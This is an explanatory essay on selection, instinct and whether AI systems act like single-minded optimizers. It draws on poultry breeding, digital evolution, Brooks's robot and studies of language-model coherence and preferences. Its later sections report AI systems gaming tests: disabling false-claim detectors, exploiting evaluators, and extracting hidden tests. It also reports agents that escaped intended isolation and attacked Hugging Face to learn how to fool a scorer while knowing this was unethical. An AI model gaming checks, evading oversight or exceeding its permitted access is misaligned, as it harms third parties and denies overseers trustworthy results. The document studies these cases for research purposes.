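Animal breeding is guided selection, in which people choose which variants to keep. It resembles AI training more than the evolution of wild foxes does, because breeders and AI developers both set the criterion and may get something they did not want.

The best-known example is an experiment on laying hens by William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* presents it as a comparison of two breeding methods. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had outproduced the others by attacking them. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

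The second half of this story is well supported. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, the share of hens that died each year in these group cages fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent. That alone could explain much of the increase in eggs, since more hens lived to keep laying.

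The first half is less secure because in that experiment Muir compared the group-selected hens with an unselected control housed one hen to a cage, not with a line bred from the best individual layers. In a companion study, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the group-selected hens with both an unselected line and a commercial strain. But the commercial birds had different ancestors, so any difference between them and Muir's hens may not come from the method of selection.

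Quail provide better evidence that choosing the best individuals can backfire. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports that Muir selected quail for their weight at six weeks while keeping them in groups of 16. When the birds in a group were unrelated, choosing the heaviest individuals made the next generations slightly lighter.

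Ellen and colleagues explain this by separating the direct effect of an animal's genes on itself, A_D, from their social effect on each of its companions, A_S. In a group of n animals, the total effect is A_D + (n − 1)A_S. Suppose a gene makes a hen more aggressive, so that she lays 10 more eggs a year and each of her 11 cagemates lays 2 fewer. The total effect is 10 − (11 × 2) = −12. If a breeder selects the best layer in each cage, the gene will spread, and once every hen has it, each will lay 12 fewer eggs a year than before. A breeder who compares whole cages will select against the gene, because each carrier lowers her cage's total.

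For unrelated animals, selecting individuals makes the population worse when the variance of the direct effect plus (n − 1) times the covariance between direct and social effects is below zero. In a cage of 12, this happens when the covariance is negative and its magnitude is more than one-eleventh of the direct variance. Larger groups therefore make the problem more likely, unless each animal's effect on its companions shrinks as the group grows. Relatedness makes it less likely, because an aggressive hen then tends to harm hens that carry the same genes. Muir's method combined relatedness with group selection, since he selected whole cages and each cage held a family.

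Breeders had overlooked the social effect because, as *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains, the older theory treated each animal's performance as independent of its companions. Once breeders knew about the effect, they could include it in selection. Ellen and colleagues describe a line in which breeders counted bouts of feather pecking and selected against it, and pecking fell significantly within three generations. But watching hens takes too much time for commercial use, and counting pecks misses the genes that make some hens more likely to be victims. Comparing families in group cages captures genetic effects on both pecking and being pecked, and nobody has to watch the hens.

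### Genetic correlation and fast-growing chickens

The hens show a particular form of genetic correlation, which means that genes associated with more of one trait are also associated with more or less of another. This happens mainly because one gene can affect several traits. When breeders change the first trait, the second changes as well, by approximately

(change in the chosen trait) × (genetic covariance of the two traits) ÷ (genetic variance of the chosen trait).

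The covariance can be positive or negative, so the trait that breeders ignore may improve. If the covariance is zero, that trait changes only by chance. The same reasoning applies to groups. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* studied two species of flour beetle in which populations differed genetically in their size and in how readily beetles left them. If the two traits are correlated, selecting populations for size will also change how many beetles leave.

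This mechanism differs somewhat from the one in the town with twelve units of land, where the AI took farmland because it could use the land for something it counted. A breeder takes nothing from the trait he ignores, but the genes he chooses have other effects, whether or not anyone knows about them.

Breeders have made broilers, the chickens people raise for meat, grow much faster. Fast-growing birds are more prone to lameness and heart failure because their legs and circulation have to support a heavy body at a very young age. Farmers slaughter most broilers at around six weeks, so health later in life adds little to the value of the meat. The birds that produce the next generation have to live longer, so breeders restrict their food to stop them from growing too heavy to stay healthy and fertile, which leaves them hungry.

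Any breeding programme limits the damage it can do, because the animals have to survive long enough to reproduce. Even a breeder who selects only for weight or egg count earns nothing from a line that dies out. But this limit protects only what chickens need in order to reproduce, which does not include freedom from pain or hunger. An AI's objective is not guaranteed to have even this limit.

### Selection inside computers

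Engineers have applied selection to computer programs and simulated creatures for decades. They make random changes to a population of designs, score the results with a fitness function, and copy the designs that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers whose experiments produced unexpected results.

In one of them, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful creatures jumped, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that tipped over and swung its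 foot into the air instead of jumping.

A second case involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code and scoring them with tests. One test for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program then got a perfect score.

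These two failures have different causes. The program that returned an empty list beat its rivals, so selection favoured the trick. The program that deleted the files gave its rivals the same perfect score, so it gained no advantage. It seems to have arisen through random changes that selection did nothing to prevent. Neither program needed any representation of the test. In both projects, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

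The collection cannot show how common such failures are, because its organizers asked for surprising stories and published the 32 they considered best of the 90 they received. Still, they think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. Most of the harm was wasted time, and someone usually discovered the problem by looking at the winning design instead of its score.

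### When a language model proposes the changes

In newer systems, a language model writes the variants and the system keeps those that score highest. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used this method to write faster code for graphics processors and appeared to achieve very large speedups. Outside users who ran the code found that some of it was no faster. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a weakness in how the evaluation program handled memory, which let some code avoid the check for correct answers.

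Another system from 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, applies the method to itself. A language model proposes changes to a programming agent's code, and the system tests the new agent and may build on it later. Its developers tried to use it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run software tools. To detect false claims, the scoring relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after a change removed the markers, which disabled the detection without fixing the fault. The developers found this by examining the record of changes.

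These outcomes resemble GenProg's, but the process behind them may be different. GenProg made random changes, so its tricks could not have come from understanding the test. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and can often recognize a test. It might propose disabling a detector in order to cheat, or it might make the change while attempting something legitimate. A high score doesn't show which happened, and selection keeps the change either way.

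### Organisms that played dead

One case from the 2018 collection looks at first like resistance to human control. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

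Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test so that its inputs resembled those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards.

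The organisms were deceptive only in effect, since none needed to know that there was a test or want to survive it. Mutations produced organisms that responded to inputs in many ways, and Ofria's test deleted those that copied quickly while it was measuring them, leaving those it failed to catch. Any process that removes only the faults it detects will tend to leave undetected ones behind, which is a real concern for people who test AI systems and retrain them when they fail.

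But the organisms could not anticipate or block Ofria's solution, which was to track copying rates along each line of descent and delete any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Alexander's cancer-curing AI, by contrast, behaves well while people can shut it down because it expects them to do so otherwise. This requires predicting a correction and acting to prevent it, which Wade's beetles, Muir's hens and Ofria's programs could not do.

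## How agents built from layers of instinct behave

Alexander's cancer-curing AI ranks every plan by one objective. Selection shaped animals by one criterion, but they do not choose their actions this way, and they still feed themselves, escape predators and raise young. Evolutionary psychologists explain this by distinguishing what selection favoured from what an animal is trying to do.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reject the idea that organisms strive to maximize their inclusive fitness. Some biologists had suggested that a single rule, such as "raise as many offspring as possible", could produce all the varied social behaviour of animals. Tooby and Cosmides think this confuses the process that built an animal with the mechanisms inside it. Selection in past generations kept mechanisms that happened to spread the genes for them, and those mechanisms now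 produce the animal's behaviour. An animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in. Its behaviour therefore promotes its fitness only as far as those conditions resemble its ancestors' in the ways that affect how its mechanisms work.

Tooby and Cosmides call such a creature an adaptation-executer, meaning that it carries out behaviours that once raised fitness but does not aim at fitness. Yudkowsky adopted the term to warn readers against looking for a designer's purpose inside the thing itself. A toaster exists because somebody wanted toast, but it does not contain that wish and will not change shape to fit a whole loaf.

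The distinction appears to be more than verbal. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did nothing but execute instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it sought strong positions, because it scored the positions it considered and chose its moves by those scores. But as far as anyone knows, nothing in a squirrel estimates how many descendants it will have.

### Squirrels and beavers

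The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes squirrels that hide nuts by instinct, plausibly without knowing that this will give them food in winter. A squirrel with a plan would probably choose places it could remember and other animals would not find. But in a small number of studies the supplement cites, squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were.

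That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful planner might also bury far more than it needed in case of theft. Beavers are a clearer case. They plug holes in response to the sound of running water, but they ignored visible, silent leaks that researchers made. An animal that wanted to keep the water in its pond would have plugged those leaks too.

*Willpower, Human and Machine* describes evolution as first building in fixed responses, such as growing toward light, and later adding more flexible drives, such as hunger and lust, which leave the animal to work out how to satisfy them. Hunger makes a person want food, for example, but no gene specifies opening a refrigerator and taking out a slice of cheese. A creature can therefore plan cleverly to satisfy one drive and still have no plan for its life as a whole.

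### A robot without a central planner

Engineers have built machines on a similar principle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, describes one that wandered around a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most mobile robots of the time passed information along a chain: they read their sensors, built a model of the world, made a plan and then drove their motors. Every link had to exist before such a robot could do anything. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead, in what he called a subsumption architecture. He listed eight levels of competence, of which he had built two and part of a third:

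- Level 0 avoids collisions. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. One module, a small program that runs independently, halts the robot if something is directly ahead. Another treats every object as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together. If the total is large enough, a third module sends a command to turn and move away.
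- Level 1 wanders. It picks a new direction every ten seconds or so and combines it with the total push from level 0, which bends the robot's path around obstacles.
- Level 2 explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this level looks for a long stretch of open space and steers the robot along it.

Levels 0 and 1 both send commands to the module that turns the robot, so the design needs a way to settle conflicts. Whenever level 1 sends a direction, its signal replaces the escape command from level 0 for a preset time. Brooks calls this suppression. Level 0 keeps running and receives no information about the level above it. If level 1 stops sending signals, the commands from level 0 get through again, so the robot can still avoid obstacles if level 1 fails.

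With level 0 alone, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With level 1 added, it set off in random directions. With level 2, it usually headed for the farthest point in the room and detoured around people who walked in front of it. Sometimes a faulty sonar reading gave it a destination behind a wall, and it stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out. No part of the robot represented being stuck, but the module that detects idleness got it out by starting a new search.

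Brooks tested the robot for only a few hours, and he admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. The design has also proved less suited to tasks that need memory, detailed maps or language. But it shows that a robot can behave sensibly without an overall objective. Someone watching it might have said that it wanted to explore without getting hurt, but none of its modules contained that aim.

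### An animal with three drives

The wiring of Brooks's robot fixed which level could suppress which, but an animal's priorities change with its needs. Brooks wanted robots' priorities to change too. He imagined a robot that hears a train while inspecting a railway line. Getting off the track becomes far more important than checking the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance as it leaves.

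Suppose an animal grazing beside a stream has three drives, each with a strength between 0 and 10, and always acts on the strongest.

| Situation | Hunger | Thirst | Fear | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 | 0 | Eats |
| After some grazing | 2 | 5 | 0 | Drinks |
| A predator appears | 2 | 5 | 9 | Runs |
| The predator has gone | 3 | 6 | 0 | Drinks |

No drive stays in control for long. Eating reduces hunger while thirst builds, and drinking does the reverse. Fear overrides both while there is danger and then fades. By contrast, an agent that maximized how much it ate would have no reason to stop when its hunger fell. It would stop to drink or flee only if dying would deprive it of future meals.

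The animal behaves as though it were trying to survive, but it contains only three numbers and a rule for comparing them, and none of these represents survival. If a mutation removed its thirst, it would die of dehydration beside the stream without registering that anything was wrong. Tooby and Cosmides give emotions a role like the one fear has in this example. They regard an emotion as an adaptation that switches the whole organism into a mode that suited a situation its ancestors met repeatedly.

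The animal's behavior in every row of the table still fits a single objective, which is to keep its strongest drive as weak as possible. If the animal could plan, and wanted to keep its strongest drive weak for the next ten years, it might dam the stream, store all the food it could find and, because the strongest drive in the table is a fear of 9, kill every predator in the region. It does none of this because it acts only on its current drives. Its moderation therefore comes partly from having several drives and partly from not looking ahead.

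### The wasp that inspects its burrow

Many people imagine instinct as much more rigid than this, and their usual example is a digger wasp of the genus Sphex. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. According to the story, she will repeat this for as long as anyone keeps moving the cricket, and she once did it forty times.

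The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the wasp anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials. He believed that God had created each species with its instincts, and he treated these wasps as exceptions. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the test on an American species, and their wasp abandoned the inspection after its prey had been moved four times on some days and seven times on another. A popular biology book of 1931, probably Wooldridge's source,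 gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

The most careful version Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's 1985 study. She tested 31 wasps, putting the prey in 15 different wrong places before returning it to the right one. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times. Ten pulled the prey in from one of the wrong places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp drags it in backwards. In some related species, the wasp also uses the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that she comes out facing her prey.

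Keijzer concludes that the evidence has been equivocal from the start, and that people repeat the story anyway. In 2007 two philosophers used it to illustrate mindless behaviour although they knew about the Peckhams' findings. Keijzer suggests that the story survives because it suits both people who think minds are unlike machines and people who think minds are machines. It also makes the wasp seem to turn suddenly from an agent into a mechanism.

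His correction shows that a creature without an overall objective need not be stupid or inflexible. It does not show that wasps reason about their burrows, and twelve of Brockmann's 31 wasps did behave much as the story says. The ethologist Gerard Baerends found that a related wasp looks after several nests at once. She inspects each one before bringing more food, and the number of caterpillars she brings depends on what she finds. But when he repeatedly moved her caterpillar at the entrance, she could repeat her routine as many as twenty times before breaking out of it. Baerends explained both results by a hierarchy of internal states, each of which allows some actions and rules out others. A wasp in the state for dragging in a caterpillar has only a few actions to choose from.

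### Whether layers make an agent safer

An AI built in layers might seem much less dangerous than one that maximizes a single objective. The planner in the town with twelve units of land took the last hundredth of a unit of farmland because its score still rose slightly. An agent whose drives weaken as it satisfies them would have stopped much earlier. Competing drives also limit one another, much as Alexander says people balance thousands of considerations without thinking about it.

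A layer can protect things that nobody thought to list. Level 0 in Brooks's robot steers away from anything its sonar detects, including a vase that its designer forgot to mention. But it does not protect things the sonar misses, or prevent harm that does not involve a collision.

Drives also go wrong in new surroundings. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but the zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of their own eggs.

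Suppose a bird's urge to sit on an egg rises by 1 for every centimetre of the egg's length, and real eggs measure between 5 and 6 centimetres. The rule makes the bird prefer its larger eggs, which may well hatch stronger chicks. A 20-centimetre plaster egg placed beside the nest would produce an urge of 20, compared with at most 6 for a real egg. Selection never acted on the bird's response to eggs that long because there were none.

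An exaggerated stimulus can also keep a drive from being satisfied. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles whose colour and dimpled glass resemble the back of a very large female. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who reported this in 1983, saw one male persist while ants bit him. Mating normally ends courtship, but the beetle cannot mate with a bottle, so his drive continues. His other drives were evidently too weak to interrupt him.

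These mistakes mostly harm the animal that makes them. Humans, who are also built from layers of instinct, are a more worrying example because they have exterminated other species without meaning to. People reached New Zealand in about the thirteenth century and hunted the moa, large flightless birds, to extinction within roughly two hundred years. The baiji, a dolphin that lived in the Yangtze, disappeared largely because it got caught in fishing gear meant for other animals, and a 2006 survey found none.

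Satiation did not stop people from hunting the moa to extinction. Each hunter presumably stopped eating when he was full, but he had a family to feed, and everyone was hungry again the next day. Satiation limits the catch even less in a market economy, because a fisherman who has eaten enough can sell the rest, and the desire for money is usually harder to satisfy than hunger. No human drive responds to the number of baiji in a river unless somebody counts the dolphins and cares about the result.

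Some people care about other species, which is a point in favour of layering. Sympathy, curiosity and a liking for animals have led people to set up nature reserves and, in the 1980s, to halt most commercial whaling, after which several whale populations recovered. A creature driven only by hunger would not have done that. But these motives protected only what people had noticed and valued, and often prevailed only after most of the animals were dead. Having several drives makes an agent less likely to pursue one thing without limit, but there may be no drive that responds to the harm it causes, and a more capable agent can cause more harm before one does.

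### Whether reflection would unify the drives

Even if layering helps, it may not last in an agent that can think about itself. Suppose the grazing animal's food and water are a kilometre apart. If it always acts on its strongest drive, it may eat only until thirst takes over, drink only until hunger takes over, and spend much of its day walking between the two. An agent that noticed this could fill up at each place before leaving. The same applies wherever one drive interferes with another, so an agent able to change itself would have many reasons to settle such conflicts in advance. It might end up ranking all its options by one consistent standard.

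In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is fairly likely that a superintelligence made by gradient descent would pass through a stage with many shallow drives, somewhat like a squirrel's. They do not expect this stage to offer much protection, because they think the superintelligence would inherit a mixture of badly aimed goals from it. On this view, the later goals come from the drives, but the satiation and mutual interference that kept the drives moderate may disappear.

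Human experience gives some reason to doubt that reflection would resolve the conflicts between an agent's drives. People reflect more than any other animal, yet most still have conflicting urges. Someone who has decided to lose weight, and understands why sweet food tastes good, may still eat the cake. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even conscious planning depends on categories that ancestral conditions shaped. If so, reflection is another mechanism with no special control over the rest. But people can barely edit their own drives, and an AI that could rewrite its own program might be able to change its drives a great deal, so the human example is weak evidence about what such an AI would do.

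Reflection need not make a complicated creature single-minded like Alexander's AI, because removing conflicts between drives does not require removing the drives. The animal that fills up before it walks still needs food, water and safety, but it meets those needs in a better order. A person who reflects on wanting both friendship and solitude usually looks for a life with room for both. An agent could likewise adopt a single standard that includes everything its separate drives had responded to. But that standard may still omit something important, and an agent that plans by it may pursue it much further than it would follow a drive that fades after a meal.

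A lot would then depend on which layers the planning part could override. In Brooks's robot, level 2 picked the destination, but the module that halted the robot in front of an obstacle worked regardless of the destination. If level 2 had been able to plan changes to the robot's wiring, disconnecting that module would have been a way to reach the destination whenever the robot stopped short of it.

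## Whether current AI systems act like single-minded optimizers

Current AI systems might resemble the grazing animal, which has competing drives, or Alexander's cancer-curing AI, which has a single objective. Researchers have looked for evidence in the mistakes language models make, the preferences they express, their internal workings, and what they do when they work alone for hours or days.

### A large collection of habits

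Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals relentlessly, but they did not think the language models of 2024 did so. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement to their book, they make a "wild guess" that such a model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorized patterns that overlap and work together.

Yudkowsky and Soares base part of their argument on how few steps a model can take in sequence. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, and each performs about four operations in sequence. The model can therefore take only about 500 sequential steps before it produces its next token (a word or part of a word), although it does billions of operations in parallel. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and continue from there. They put its planning somewhere near a beaver's and well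 above a Sphex wasp's.

In August 2025 they added that newer systems seemed somewhat less shallow. By then developers had reasoning models, which get far past 500 by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

But newer models could think more deeply without their habits merging into one objective, because depth and single-mindedness are different properties. A thoughtful person has many aims, while a thermostat, which is about as shallow as a control system can be, responds to one quantity.

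### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour fits a single goal, and he called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He asked 14 scientists he knew to list and then rank 60 organisms, people, organizations and machine learning models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, meaning how well one fixed goal explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

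The raters also considered machine learning models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it in ways that raise their fitness.

He calls the survey a pilot, and its raters disagreed widely about coherence. People may also have trouble telling what a clever creature is trying to do. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

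Even if the hypothesis is right, incoherent systems could be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. An entity that has 100 units of ability and applies 30 per cent of them coherently has 30 effective units, while one that has 10 units and applies 80 per cent has 8. A reader of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, commented that his argument seems to need a further premise, that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it plans more coherently. The hunters who exterminated the moa are a counterexample, since they did not plan to do so.

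### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, typically gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, while a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on probabilities.

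Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were right about as often. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about disconnecting it, it responded differently in nearly every attempt. One would not expect this from a system with a fixed drive to survive.

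Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

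When the researchers averaged several answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence is only a ratio, variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent. The critique also points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, and that the study largely ignores systems that deliberately hide their goals.

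The measure also tracks results rather than aims. A weak chess player, for example, loses in different ways while trying to win every game. Exam questions also give a model little opportunity to pursue an unintended goal. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks involved no meaningful gap between the training objective and what its designers intended. They worry that where such a gap exists, it will come to cause most of the error as models improve. Their study is good evidence that long tasks will go wrong in varied ways, but little evidence about the problem Gao and colleagues studied, in which the score itself is faulty.

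### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more support for the optimizer picture. They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

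They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. On this scale, the value of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

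Such a scale fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as standard decision theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

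Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

A system can weigh many things consistently without being single-minded, and these rankings covered lives, money, pets, politics and much else. One of the findings is also evidence against a fixed long-term objective. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, it discounted the later sums hyperbolically, as people often do. Someone with this pattern may prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far away but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close, which a planner with one unchanging objective would not do.

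Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such rankings stay the same when the task changes. They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. Over more than 1.2 million choices, the broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the order within categories changed a good deal. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

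In a companion test, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the task significantly altered Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in 33 of 60 comparisons, but the smallest model's choices in only 15. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models settle into one fixed set of values.

Some of the variation may be competent writing, since a model drafting a Reddit post has reason to choose what a Reddit user would. But the answers a model gives without a writing task may also come from playing a role. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict one model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. An agent guided by different drives at different times would show roughly the same pattern.

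It's also unclear how much these rankings affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the work models produced when it would lead to an outcome they ranked high with the work they produced when it would lead to one they ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which was which, and rated it no better when the outcome was a preferred one. Other cues did change the quality. A model's choices between outcomes and the effort it puts into its work may therefore come from separate habits.

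### Signs of planning inside a model

Researchers can also look for preferences and plans in a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to this activity, to predict how highly a model would rank an outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as preference scales fitted directly to those choices. This suggests the models represent something like value internally, although a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

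More direct evidence of planning comes from rhyming verse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhymes before it begins a line. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began the second. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one, which a chain of simple reflexes would not do.

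The model's plan for one line of verse is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since it was writing a poem only because someone had asked for one. A system could plan single-mindedly during one task and carry no objective over to the next. Long tasks are therefore especially informative, because they give one objective time to displace other considerations.

### Cheating on long tasks

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it counted the model's cheating (METR 2026).

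Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

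METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that would reveal hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

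### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The fullest record of agents pursuing a goal over several days comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag in 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises, so many agents had an impossible task.

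OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined what the agents were trying to achieve.

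The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents could already produce the flags. But they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They wanted to make their records look legitimate and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' inference about the scorer was wrong. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag.

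The agents disregarded the rules of the exercise, their intended isolation from one another, and the interests of a company unrelated to their task. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the activity as out of scope and unethical but took part anyway, which is the gap Alexander described between knowing and being motivated. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted that agent's name published so that people could honour it.

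The agents did help each other, however. Some ended their own runs early or risked breaking their own targets so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. Many of these agents had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. But some also set up programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them, and one called this altruistic in its reasoning. The agent that first suggested these programs removed its own shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high. An agent that maximized only its own score would have had no reason to make such sacrifices. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour, but the investigators did not look into this.

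The incident only partly fits each picture. The group pursued the same broad aim for days, so its behaviour did not become random over a long task. But the agents were often confused and made many errors. Some deleted files that they suspected the scorer would never consult. Others worked hard to disguise their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too.

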